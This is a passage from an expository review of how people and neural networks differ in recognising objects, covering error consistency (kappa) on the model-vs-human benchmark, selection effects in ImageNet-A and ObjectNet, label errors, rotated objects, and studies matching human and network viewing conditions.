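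| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | Observed agreement with people | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72% | – | 0.43 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.758 | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67% | 0.733 | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 1.3 million | 71% | 0.738 | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.665 | 0.208 |
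| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.764 | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.597 | 0.165 |

Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained largely on labels produced by another network, was the most accurate model and had the highest observed agreement with people. But its κ was about the same as AlexNet's, because its high accuracy alone would produce most of that agreement.

In the experiments with sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On sketches, a few models trained on very large datasets, including CLIP and SWSL, agreed more with people than with standard networks. In the other 12 experiments, the best networks were more accurate than people, and more accurate networks did not have higher κ.

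The limits on κ would produce part of this pattern by themselves, because the highest possible κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches that of people and falls once it exceeds theirs. If people are right on 70% of the images, the limit rises from 0.31 to 1 as a network improves from 30% to 70%, then falls to 0.22 as it reaches 95%. Qian and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain why models trained on large datasets seem more human-like when measured by κ.

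Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. CLIP and the vision transformer in the table were both right on about 71% of the images, but their κ values were 0.281 and 0.222. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes chosen to mislead it, provides another exception. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of this training. From the version with none to the version with the most, κ rose from 0.178 to 0.240 while accuracy fell from 55% to 50%.

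Across 52 models, a regression on training-set size, network design and training method explained about half of the variance in κ. κ was higher for models with large training sets, and higher for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, made no significant difference on its own.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP did best. A large dataset isn't enough, since Noisy Student was trained on a comparable number of images. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so they also tested whether better labels explained CLIP's results. They used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this network was hardly more accurate or more consistent with people than an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on captions isn't enough either, since a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50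 instead of a vision transformer also did poorly. They concluded that the design and the training method matter in combination. CLIP may also have had an advantage in some experiments because it had probably been trained on more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than the ImageNet networks.

Results on the benchmark also suggest why networks agree so much with one another. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, two networks of different designs trained on the same images should agree more than two networks of the same design trained on different images. They compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different design trained on the same photographs, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures in altered styles.

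| κ between ResNet-50 and | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Training data mattered more than design in every experiment, although hardly at all on silhouettes. The 0.09 on stylised images probably exaggerates the effect, because the second network had trained on such images and was presumably much more accurate on them, which would again limit κ.

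### Children, adults and networks

The participants in these experiments were adults with decades of visual experience. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, asked whether children find the same distorted images hard. They tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, in an experiment presented as a game. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and participants pointed to one of 16 icons on a sheet of paper. One group saw images in which up to 35% of the pixels had been turned black or white, another saw images with scrambled local detail, and a third saw cue-conflict images. Five networks, trained on between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion images, classified the same pictures.

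On distorted images, κ averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups (4–6, 7–9 and adults) and 0.127 between networks and people. On undistorted images, κ between networks and people was at chance. This is weak evidence about whether they make the same errors, because Huber and colleagues had selected photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, so adults made few errors on them.

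The youngest children tended to fail on the same distorted images as older people, even though they were clearly less accurate. They had particular trouble with some categories and recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Like adults, they relied on shape, with a shape bias of 0.88 at ages 4 to 6. The pattern of human errors therefore seems to be largely in place by early childhood.

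People seem to need much less data than networks to learn to recognise distorted objects. Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen by counting eye fixations. Even if every fixation counts as a new image, the most robust network needed about ten times as many images as 13- to 15-year-olds to perform about as well. The estimate is rough because a child's successive views overlap heavily, while a network's training images mostly do not.

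The difference between 0.361 and 0.127 is harder to interpret, partly because unequal accuracy lowers κ. The two networks trained only on ImageNet were far less accurate than people on the distorted images, while some of the others were more accurate. The study also had only three adults per experiment.

### How stable the rankings are

The original reports gave one κ per model and ranked the models by it, but they did not show how much the ranking depended on the particular images. Klein and colleagues checked this in 2025 by resampling the benchmark's data 10,000 times and repeating the whole calculation, including all three rounds of averaging.

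People still agreed with each other more than any of the 52 models agreed with people. The ranking of the models was less certain, because no model's 95% interval was clearly separate from those of the models ranked next to it. Small differences in κ therefore don't justify preferring one network to another.

Klein and colleagues measured how much the overall ranking changed with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. The average τ between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% reversed. (Klein and colleagues report that 88% kept their order, but that is the difference between the two shares.) With 52 models there are 1,326 pairs, so a typical resample reverses about 80 of them. The data are therefore enough to distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom,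 but usually not a model from its neighbours.

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in how consistent they are with people, since an interval for the difference between them could be narrower and might exclude zero for some models ranked next to each other. But the intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only four people in most experiments. Two versions of ResNet-50 in the benchmark, both trained on ImageNet without adversarial examples but by different groups, had κ values of 0.208 and 0.178. That difference is about as large as the one between CLIP and the runner-up.

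Results for a single distortion are more uncertain than the overall average. The 17 experiments do not all rank the models the same way, although every pair of rankings is positively correlated. A claim that one network makes more human-like errors "on noisy images" therefore needs its own confidence interval, even if the overall score is fairly stable.

Klein and colleagues also analysed Brain-Score, which had added error consistency on the benchmark's images to its measures of behaviour. Brain-Score divides each κ by the human–human level for the same condition. It does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them. They estimated confidence intervals by simulating answers with their copying model, using each model's published κ and a plausible guess at its accuracy. Among the 30 models with the highest κ, a vision transformer trained by the CLIP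 method came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals are less reliable than those for the original benchmark because they depend on the guessed accuracies. Scores on the two benchmarks are also not directly comparable, because Brain-Score puts a grey border around the images, which in effect shrinks them.

### The highest score a model could reach

A κ of 0.281 should be compared with the highest value a model could reach on this benchmark, which is below 1 because people disagree with one another. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* calculates this limit using a hypothetical model that is given every participant's answers and gets right whichever images maximise its average κ with the participants.

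If the number of images the model gets right is fixed, its κ with each person depends only on how many of those images the person also got right. Each image the model gets right then adds a fixed amount to its average κ, depending on which people also got it right. The average is highest when the model gets right the images that add the most. If everyone is equally accurate, these are the images that the most people recognised.

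Repeating this for every possible number of correct answers gives the best κ at each accuracy for one benchmark condition. The last step combines the results from all 46 conditions and discards any combination that another one beats on both κ and accuracy. The remaining combinations form a frontier, along which a model can gain accuracy only by losing κ.

The frontier starts at a κ of 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%, below people's average of 72%. From there, κ has to fall as accuracy rises, reaching 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. To become more accurate, the imaginary model has to correctly classify images that most people got wrong, which reduces its agreement with them.

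The peak is well above the human–human level of 0.43 because the imaginary model follows the group. On the perceptual grouping tasks in *More Accurate, Less Human*, the strongest real models also exceed the average pair of people, reaching 0.54–0.59. On model-vs-human, the best result in the frontier study was 0.38, from a network that received filtered images.

However, a realistic target is lower than 0.674. The imaginary model matches the answers it is scored against, including errors that participants made only because they blinked or pressed the wrong button. With four people in most experiments, such accidents can affect which images count as hard. The same answers would probably score lower against four new people. Scores above the frontier are impossible, but a model that captured everything stable about human vision could still score well below it.

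### Whether a low κ proves a different strategy

When two observers' accuracies are far apart, a κ near zero does not show that they use different strategies. For example, if a short-sighted woman recognises 80% of a set of pictures without her glasses and 99% with them, κ between her two sets of answers cannot exceed 0.08, even if her brain processes what reaches it in the same way both times.

For the 2020 cue-conflict images and line drawings, κ therefore adds little to what the accuracies already show. People named the shape of 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 named it for 18%, mostly because the network followed texture instead. These accuracies alone are good evidence that people and the network clearly do not classify the images by the same rule. The low κ does not establish that the shapes that are hard for the network differ from those that are hard for people.

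Noisy Student differs from people partly because it is right more often. A model that processed images just as people do, but with less noise, would also differ from them somewhat for this reason.

The best evidence for a real difference comes from models about as accurate as people. CLIP was right on 71% of the benchmark's images and people on 72%, yet its κ with them was 0.281, compared with 0.43 between people. Much higher values were mathematically possible at that accuracy. Similar averages don't fully settle the question, because a model can be better than people on noisy images and worse on silhouettes, and these differences limit κ separately in each condition. Klein and colleagues found large accuracy gaps between models and people in many of the benchmark's conditions, while pairs of people were usually closer, so we should expect κ to be higher between people for that reason alone.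 The researchers advise against dropping the mismatched conditions, because each model would then be tested on a different set.

Even at equal accuracy, a low κ between people and networks does not necessarily mean that they use different strategies, because some of the disagreement may come from differences in input. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, through the optics of the eye, while the networks received every pixel.

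## Using images that are hard without being distorted

People and networks might differ on images that nobody has to recognise outside the laboratory, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and still agree on ordinary photographs. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, who used noise and blur, accept that it is unclear how far differences on distorted images carry over to unaltered ones.

Robustness to artificial distortions may not carry over to difficult natural photographs. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures cope much better with artificial distortions, but Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that such training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on difficult natural photographs by only 0.13 percentage points, from about 2%.

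The alternative to distorting images is to collect natural photographs that are already hard. But the rule for choosing them can create or hide a gap between people and networks.

### Photographs that a network got wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues built their set, ImageNet-A, from the failures of a standard network:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, avoiding pairs that are easy to confuse, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then downloaded photographs with matching user labels from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
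2. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct category a probability above 15%.
3. For variety, they kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the categories picked out photographs that were clear and showed only one of them.

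For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, then limited how often the same confusion could recur, which left 1,452. The students picked 80 of these. The whole set has 7,500 images. Many of the errors seem to come from backgrounds, since networks associated snow with shovels and wood with nails.

This kind of filtering guarantees a gap, because the two ResNet-50s are wrong on every image in the set and anyone who recognises even one image does better. This would happen even if the person and the network were equally good at recognising objects. Suppose each is right on a share p of the original photographs. Among those the network gets wrong, the person is right on a share p(1 − κ), with κ measured on the original photographs, so the gap disappears only if κ is 1. If p is 0.9 and κ is 0.5, the person recognises 45% of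 the selected images and the network recognises none. If the researchers had instead kept the photographs that the person got wrong, the network would have been 45 points ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. By the formula, accuracy that high would suggest a κ near 0 on the original photographs. But the students had already rejected photographs they found unclear, so the selection favoured people a second time.

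ImageNet-A gives better evidence about how networks compare with each other. Ordinary networks correctly classify at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs in these 200 categories. A network whose errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's should have scored nearly as high on ImageNet-A, but DenseNet-121 scored about 2% and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. These scores show that networks share many of their failures, as does the high κ between networks on distorted images.

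ImageNet-A is a riskier basis for deciding which design is better. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%, but the set is a collection of ResNet-50's failures, so a network that resembles ResNet-50 starts at a disadvantage. The scores also don't measure how often networks fail on dragonflies in general, because the set includes only about one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs.

### Photographs taken to order

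Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid online workers to photograph household objects at home. For each photograph, the instructions specified at random one of four kinds of room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. A box drawn over the phone's camera view showed the worker how to line the object up. A chair in ObjectNet may therefore lie on its side in a washroom instead of standing upright in typical surroundings, as chairs usually do in ImageNet. Because of this randomness, the background and pose give little clue to the object.

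The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 in 313 categories. They told the people checking the images to be lenient, so that hard but valid ones would stay in. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 were 40–45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

No network's errors determined which photographs went into ObjectNet, so the selection did not guarantee this gap. Barbu and colleagues did remove photographs of screens, partly because networks classified them very easily, and this worked slightly against networks. The cause of the gap is less clear, because ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in more than background, rotation and viewpoint. In a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), networks gained roughly 20–30 points when given only the part of the photograph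 containing the object. Much of their difficulty therefore came from the rest of the scene, although a gap of at least 15 points remained. ObjectNet also leaves out cars, living things and anything else that workers could not easily and safely move around at home.

The best models have since caught up on both sets. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), a dual encoder, scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 still had the highest averages when *IronViT* (September 2026) compared them with newer models on ImageNet and four harder variants, including ImageNet-A.

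The score of 92.6% is slightly above the estimate for people, but it does not show that the model makes human-like errors. The model still misclassifies about 555 images, and we would need individual people's answers to know whether people find the same images hard. Some of the gain may also come from memorization. ImageNet-A's photographs come from public websites, so a training set of billions of web images may include some of them. Barbu and colleagues tried to prevent this with ObjectNet by banning any training on it and putting a one-pixel red border around each image, which makes copies easier to trace.

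### Viewing time as a measure of difficulty

ObjectNet was hard for the networks of 2019, but not necessarily for people. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* by measuring how long people need to see an image to recognize it. An earlier study, *How hard can it be?* (2017), had scored 11,540 photographs by how long people took to decide whether each one contained a given object. Mayo and colleagues instead controlled how long each image stayed on the screen.

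The experiment used 4,771 photographs of 50 kinds of household object, each cropped around the object. About half came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet. On each trial, an image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a backward mask. The participant then chose among the 50 names without a time limit. The 2,647 online workers gave 200,382 answers, or seven per image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most participants recognised it.

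By this measure, ObjectNet is hardly more difficult for people than ImageNet. Both consist mostly of images that people recognise very quickly. Mayo and colleagues suspect that the usual way of building datasets excludes hard images, because it keeps only images that several labellers quickly agree on.

Images that people need longer to recognise are also harder for networks. The table shows some of the models' accuracies on the easiest and hardest groups of images.

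| Model | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 65% | 80% | 27% |
| Noisy Student | 95% | 66% | 77% | 21% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 99% | 81% | 97% | 45% |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 97% | 86% | 94% | 57% |
| CLIP (ViT-L, larger images) | 98% | 74% | 97% | 70% |

People and networks therefore agree to some extent about which images are hard. But people found ImageNet and ObjectNet about equally difficult, while most networks did far worse on ObjectNet, especially on its harder images. CLIP was the main exception. This may be partly because Mayo and colleagues gave every other model extra training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 categories, which could have helped those models on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet.

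In a laboratory check, 12 people recognised nearly all of 200 of the images when they had ten seconds. The way the images were grouped partly explains this, because an image can have a minimum viewing time of ten seconds only if most online participants recognised it at that duration. Images that most people never recognised are not in any group, so the grouping favours people, though less than the filter behind ImageNet-A does. The grouping is also imprecise because each image has only seven answers per duration, so an image that 70% of people can recognise will fail to get a majority about one time in eight.

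Mayo and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 tended to learn images with long viewing times late in training, settle on a label for them only in its later layers, and misclassify them after very small changes. These three properties sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy. Guessing among three equally common groups would give 33%, so most of what makes an image hard for people remains unexplained.

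Viewing time measures how hard an image is for people in general. Each session covered only 50 images, so the data are poorly suited to testing whether a network makes the same errors as an individual person.

### Images that nearly every network gets right or wrong

Researchers can also measure difficulty by how many networks fail. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 11 very different models, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a recurrent network, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They called an image trivial if all the models got it right and impossible if all got it wrong, allowing one exception in each case. They found that 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Only the remaining 42.5% were of much use for distinguishing one model from another.

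In a second test, Meding and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 and changed one thing at a time, such as the order of the training images, the training algorithm or the architecture. κ between the original and the altered network was about 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than allowing tiny random variations in the hardware's calculations. All the networks had similar accuracies (66–71%), so differences in accuracy did not limit κ much.

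Networks may therefore agree so strongly because the images give them few chances to differ. To test this, Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, and κ between many pairs of networks fell to nearly zero. They conclude that these images had hidden real differences between the networks.

However, some of this fall comes from how the images were selected. If every image that two networks both get right or both get wrong were removed, only disagreements would remain, and κ would be negative however similar the networks were. The effect is weaker, but still present, when images are removed only if nearly a dozen networks agree on them. The in-between images are useful for telling networks apart, but κ on them understates how much the networks agree on ordinary photographs.

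Meding and colleagues also tested whether people can foresee machine errors, which is one thing writers may mean when they dispute that such errors are alien. Participants saw a trivial image beside an impossible one and judged which would be easier for a network. They were right 81.4% of the time, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. They also tended to misjudge the same pairs, with an average κ of 0.59 between participants. But the pairs were extreme, and predicting how one network will classify one photograph is presumably much harder. Participants also did not name the objects, so we don't know whether they would have got the impossible images wrong themselves.

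Eight other people described what was in a sample of the images. Networks averaged 61% accuracy on images where the objects looked normal and 34% where the presentation was very odd. They averaged 64% where one category clearly dominated the picture and 37% where none did. In that last group, it may be unclear which object the official label refers to.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If every network "fails" on a photograph, the label may be wrong. Meding and colleagues used an audit by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues that found errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels. Meding and colleagues think label errors explain only a small part of the impossible group, but one of their own samples suggests a larger role. They drew 100 images from each of the three groups, removed those with known label errors, and cut the groups to equal size, which left 57 in each. At least one group must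 therefore have had about 43 faulty labels, presumably the impossible one.

Faulty labels also make recent models look worse than they are. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), newer models correctly classified 83–85% of the original validation images and 91–93% of a cleaned version. Cleaning eliminated about half of their apparent errors, but some of these may have been real, because cleaning can also remove photographs that are merely difficult.

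People's apparent errors have the same problem. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann re-examined 788 misclassified photographs and found that at least 74 had ambiguous labels. For their own experiment, they cut the original 16 categories to eight that do not overlap, looked through about 8,000 photographs by hand, and kept about 900 per category.

Even a few wrong labels can change κ drastically when observers are accurate. Suppose a person and a network each misidentify 5% of objects, their errors are unrelated, and 6% of the labels are wrong. If both ignore the wrong labels and name what they see, both are scored as wrong on all the mislabelled images, and κ is 0.53. If the network has instead learned to reproduce the wrong labels, κ is about −0.04. The true κ is 0 in both cases. The problem is smaller on distorted images because real errors far outnumber those caused by wrong labels.

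Keeping only the images that a network gets wrong raises the proportion that are mislabelled. If 1% of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs had shown something else, about 814 would have had the wrong label. A good network would name most of these correctly, but its answers would not match the labels, so the images would pass the filter. Up to 9% of the remaining 8,925 photographs would then have been mislabelled. The students' review of every image was therefore essential to ImageNet-A.

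### Objects in unusual poses

Labels are more reliable when researchers create the images from three-dimensional models, because they know what each object is. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showing 51 kinds of object without a background. They point out that turning an object changes its whole outline and can hide important parts, whereas blur, noise and altered textures mostly change local details.

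They used Noisy Student to choose the poses and did not test it afterwards. The 147 images consisted of 51 of upright objects, 51 of rotated objects that Noisy Student recognised and 45 of rotated objects that it got wrong. For each image, the observer chose between the correct name and a wrong one. The wrong name was Noisy Student's answer if it had misidentified the object, and usually its second choice if it had been right.

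Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, in both cases followed by a backward mask. All 24 then saw the same images again with no time limit. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Observer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
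| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Rotation hardly affected people when they had unlimited time, while the vision networks lost more than 30 points. Gemini did about as well as people, but Ollikka and colleagues warn that its training data may have included the objects, since the models of them were available online.

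Half the rotated images were chosen because a network had misclassified them, so the overall gap is partly a result of the selection. A fairer test uses only the rotated images that Noisy Student got right. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on these, while the best of the five vision networks scored 82%, so some of the gap is real. This test may still put networks at a disadvantage, because the wrong option was usually one that a network had rated as likely. The five networks averaged only 54% on the images that Noisy Student got wrong, compared with 80% on those it got right. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, which again suggests that networks share failures that people do not.

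Ollikka and colleagues found that people who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the five networks, which makes this a good case for comparing errors. These people mostly failed on different images from the networks. Error consistency (κ) was significantly higher among the networks than between networks and people (p = 0.0004). The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. People had trouble with jellyfish at 40 milliseconds because they are shaped roughly like lampshades, while the networks could use the surface pattern.

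The evidence that people and networks make different errors is suggestive but limited. Each person saw only a third of the images, so Ollikka and colleagues combined the answers of three people into one artificial observer. They treated 30 pairs of observers as independent, although the pairs involved only five networks and four artificial observers. With 96 rotated images, the 95% interval for any single κ would be about 0.4 wide. Hurried people were also less predictable than networks, and random lapses alone would lower their agreement with any observer. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann have since tested the effect of viewing time with many more images, though they distorted the images with noise and blur.

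### Choosing an image set

1. Find out whose answers determined which images went in. If the set consists of one network's failures, its low score there is not evidence that people see better. If people rejected images that they found unclear, a high human score is also partly a product of the selection.
2. Keep a random sample from before the filtering and compute κ on it too. A large difference between the two values means that the filter is affecting the result.
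3. If you need more hard images than a random sample provides, choose them using people and networks that will not take part in the comparison. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to share failures, so include some with different training data.
4. Have people check the labels without seeing any observer's answers. They should check the images that everyone got right as well. Correcting only a network's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it.
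5. Run a pilot to check that both people and networks make enough errors and that the images vary in difficulty. A set of 1,000 images may contain only a few hundred that distinguish one network from another.
6. Make sure that you have individual people's answers to the same images, or collect them. Of the 101 papers on visual question-answering benchmarks that *HumanVQA* reviewed, 52 gave no human results at all, and a published average is not enough to compute κ.
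7. Check that people can see what they need to see. In *HumanVQA*, strong models sometimes got items right that most people missed. Three benchmarks supplied 76% of these items but only 30% of all items, perhaps because some of the targets were too small to make out on a participant's screen.
8. Find out whether the models could have trained on the images. For recent models with undisclosed training data, new photographs are safer than any set that has been online for years.

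## Matching what people and networks get to see

Part of the gap between people and networks might come from differences in input. In the model-vs-human benchmark, for example, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Three studies from 2026 changed the viewing conditions to test how much such differences matter.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that two systems can behave differently without differing in ability. The argument uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense of "swim".

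Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which shows that their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Tests of this kind can also confirm a difference in capacity. A chimpanzee may fail to learn English only because its vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language itself.

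Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and gives a case in which each one shrank an apparent difference:

- Give machines human limits. Tiny changes to an image can mislead a network while people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still mislead networks fitted with a simulated retina. The resulting pictures also misled people who saw them briefly.
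- Give people machine limits. Networks confidently label some meaningless patterns as, for example, a crossword puzzle, partly because they have to choose one of their labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. Ullman and colleagues found that people abruptly stop recognising an object once the visible patch of it becomes too small, whereas networks get worse gradually. However, they had used people's answers to choose the patches. Christina Funke and colleagues used a network's answers instead, and the network's accuracy dropped just as abruptly.

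Firestone also describes a difference that seemed to remain after all three. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people do easily. People did better despite their limited eyesight, and both people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks without feedback have a fundamental problem with visual relations. However, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback may not be necessary for such tasks.

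Firestone also applies the argument to Brain-Score, on which a small child would probably get a low score for behaviour despite having a human brain. This objection is fair for scores based on accuracy but weaker for κ. In Huber and colleagues' study, κ between age groups was nearly three times as high as κ between networks and people, even though the youngest children were less accurate than adults.

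In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) are much more sceptical of networks as models of people. They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour, since a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one but works differently. Networks can also succeed through shortcuts. When Malhotra and colleagues added a barely visible pixel to images, with its position indicating the category, networks learned to use the pixel and ignored the object.

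Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that change one property of an image at a time, and they criticise benchmarks for averaging over such changes. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives an example. When researchers swapped an object's upper and lower parts, people changed their classification but the network didn't. The parts themselves were the same, so poor eyesight or a lack of time can't easily explain the difference.

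Bowers and colleagues also cite as evidence the near-chance κ values from 2020 and a κ of 0.17 between people and the ten leading Brain-Score models on line drawings. Unequal accuracy makes these figures weaker evidence than they look. Wichmann and Geirhos likewise expect a model of human vision to fail in the same ways people do.

Firestone's warning against inferring different abilities from different behaviour is compatible with Bowers and colleagues' warning against inferring a shared mechanism from similar behaviour. They differ mainly over who has to do the extra work. Firestone wants researchers who report a difference to rule out superficial causes first, whereas Bowers and colleagues want researchers who propose a model to run tests that the model would probably fail if it were wrong. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues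 (2021) thought it was still unclear whether networks really lack human-like visual effects or whether the comparisons had been unfair.

Experiments can help settle whether a particular constraint causes the gap between people and networks. If it does, κ should rise when researchers remove the constraint or impose it on both.

### Shortening human viewing time

Networks predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex quite well, but they make different errors from people. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann tested one way to reconcile these findings. When an image reaches the eye, a first wave of activity passes through the visual areas mainly in one direction, as it does in a standard network. Later, feedback from higher areas, memory and other processes can change the answer. If networks are good models of the first wave, people should make more network-like errors when they have no time for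 the later processing. κ would then be near zero for images shown too briefly to see, peak at some short exposure, and fall again as people got more time.

Eight people viewed photographs, each shown for one of six durations, from 8.3 milliseconds (a single frame of the screen) to 267 milliseconds, and followed by a backward mask. Participants then had 800 milliseconds to touch one of eight symbols, such as a boat or a bear. Their median response time, measured from when the image appeared, was 694 milliseconds, compared with 863 milliseconds in the 2021 benchmark experiments, where people used a mouse. Ten networks, from AlexNet to a vision transformer trained by the CLIP method, classified the same images. Networks have no viewing time, so the researchers compared the same network answers with the human answers at every duration.

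People correctly identified 40% of images after seeing them for 17 milliseconds, when guessing would give 12.5%. After 267 milliseconds they were right on 95% of clear images, 91% of noisy ones and 87% of blurred ones. The predicted peak in κ did not appear for the noisy and blurred images, which produced enough errors for a stable estimate. Instead, κ rose with viewing time from about 0 at 8.3 milliseconds and never exceeded the level of about 0.4 found in earlier work. From 17 milliseconds on, people agreed with one another more than with the networks. The results hardly changed when the researchers kept only the faster half of the answers, which were 80 milliseconds quicker on average.

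Differences in accuracy make the results at the shortest exposures harder to interpret. The newer networks were right on about 87% of noisy images and 83% of blurred ones. If a person is right on 40%, her κ with such a network cannot exceed about 0.25, whichever images she recognises. This limit doesn't apply to κ between two people who are each right on 40%. Accuracy alone may therefore explain part of the gap at 17 milliseconds and part of the rise in κ between people and networks at longer exposures. A modest resemblance between people and the newer networks at short exposures could also have been missed. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap at 267 milliseconds, where people and the newer networks were about equally accurate.

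The gap was already there when people answered in about 700 milliseconds, so slow processes such as deliberation are unlikely to cause most of it, but the experiment does not rule out fast feedback. In a separate test, participants needed 367 milliseconds just to touch a highlighted symbol, which leaves about 300 milliseconds for everything else. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that respond selectively to particular images, so feedback could have acted during the remaining 200 milliseconds or so. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann suggest measuring brain activity or rapid eye movements to detect decisions earlier.

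Hurrying people can make them as inaccurate as a network without making their errors much more like the network's, as Ollikka and colleagues had already found with rotated objects.

### Blurring what networks see

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, by Wolff, Klein and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and limits what the networks see. Low-pass filtering, like blurring, removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. Wolff and colleagues blurred the benchmark's images and had a large OpenCLIP model, a publicly available CLIP-type dual encoder, classify them without any retraining. The existing human answers came from people who had seen the images without this extra blur.

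| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to human answers | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

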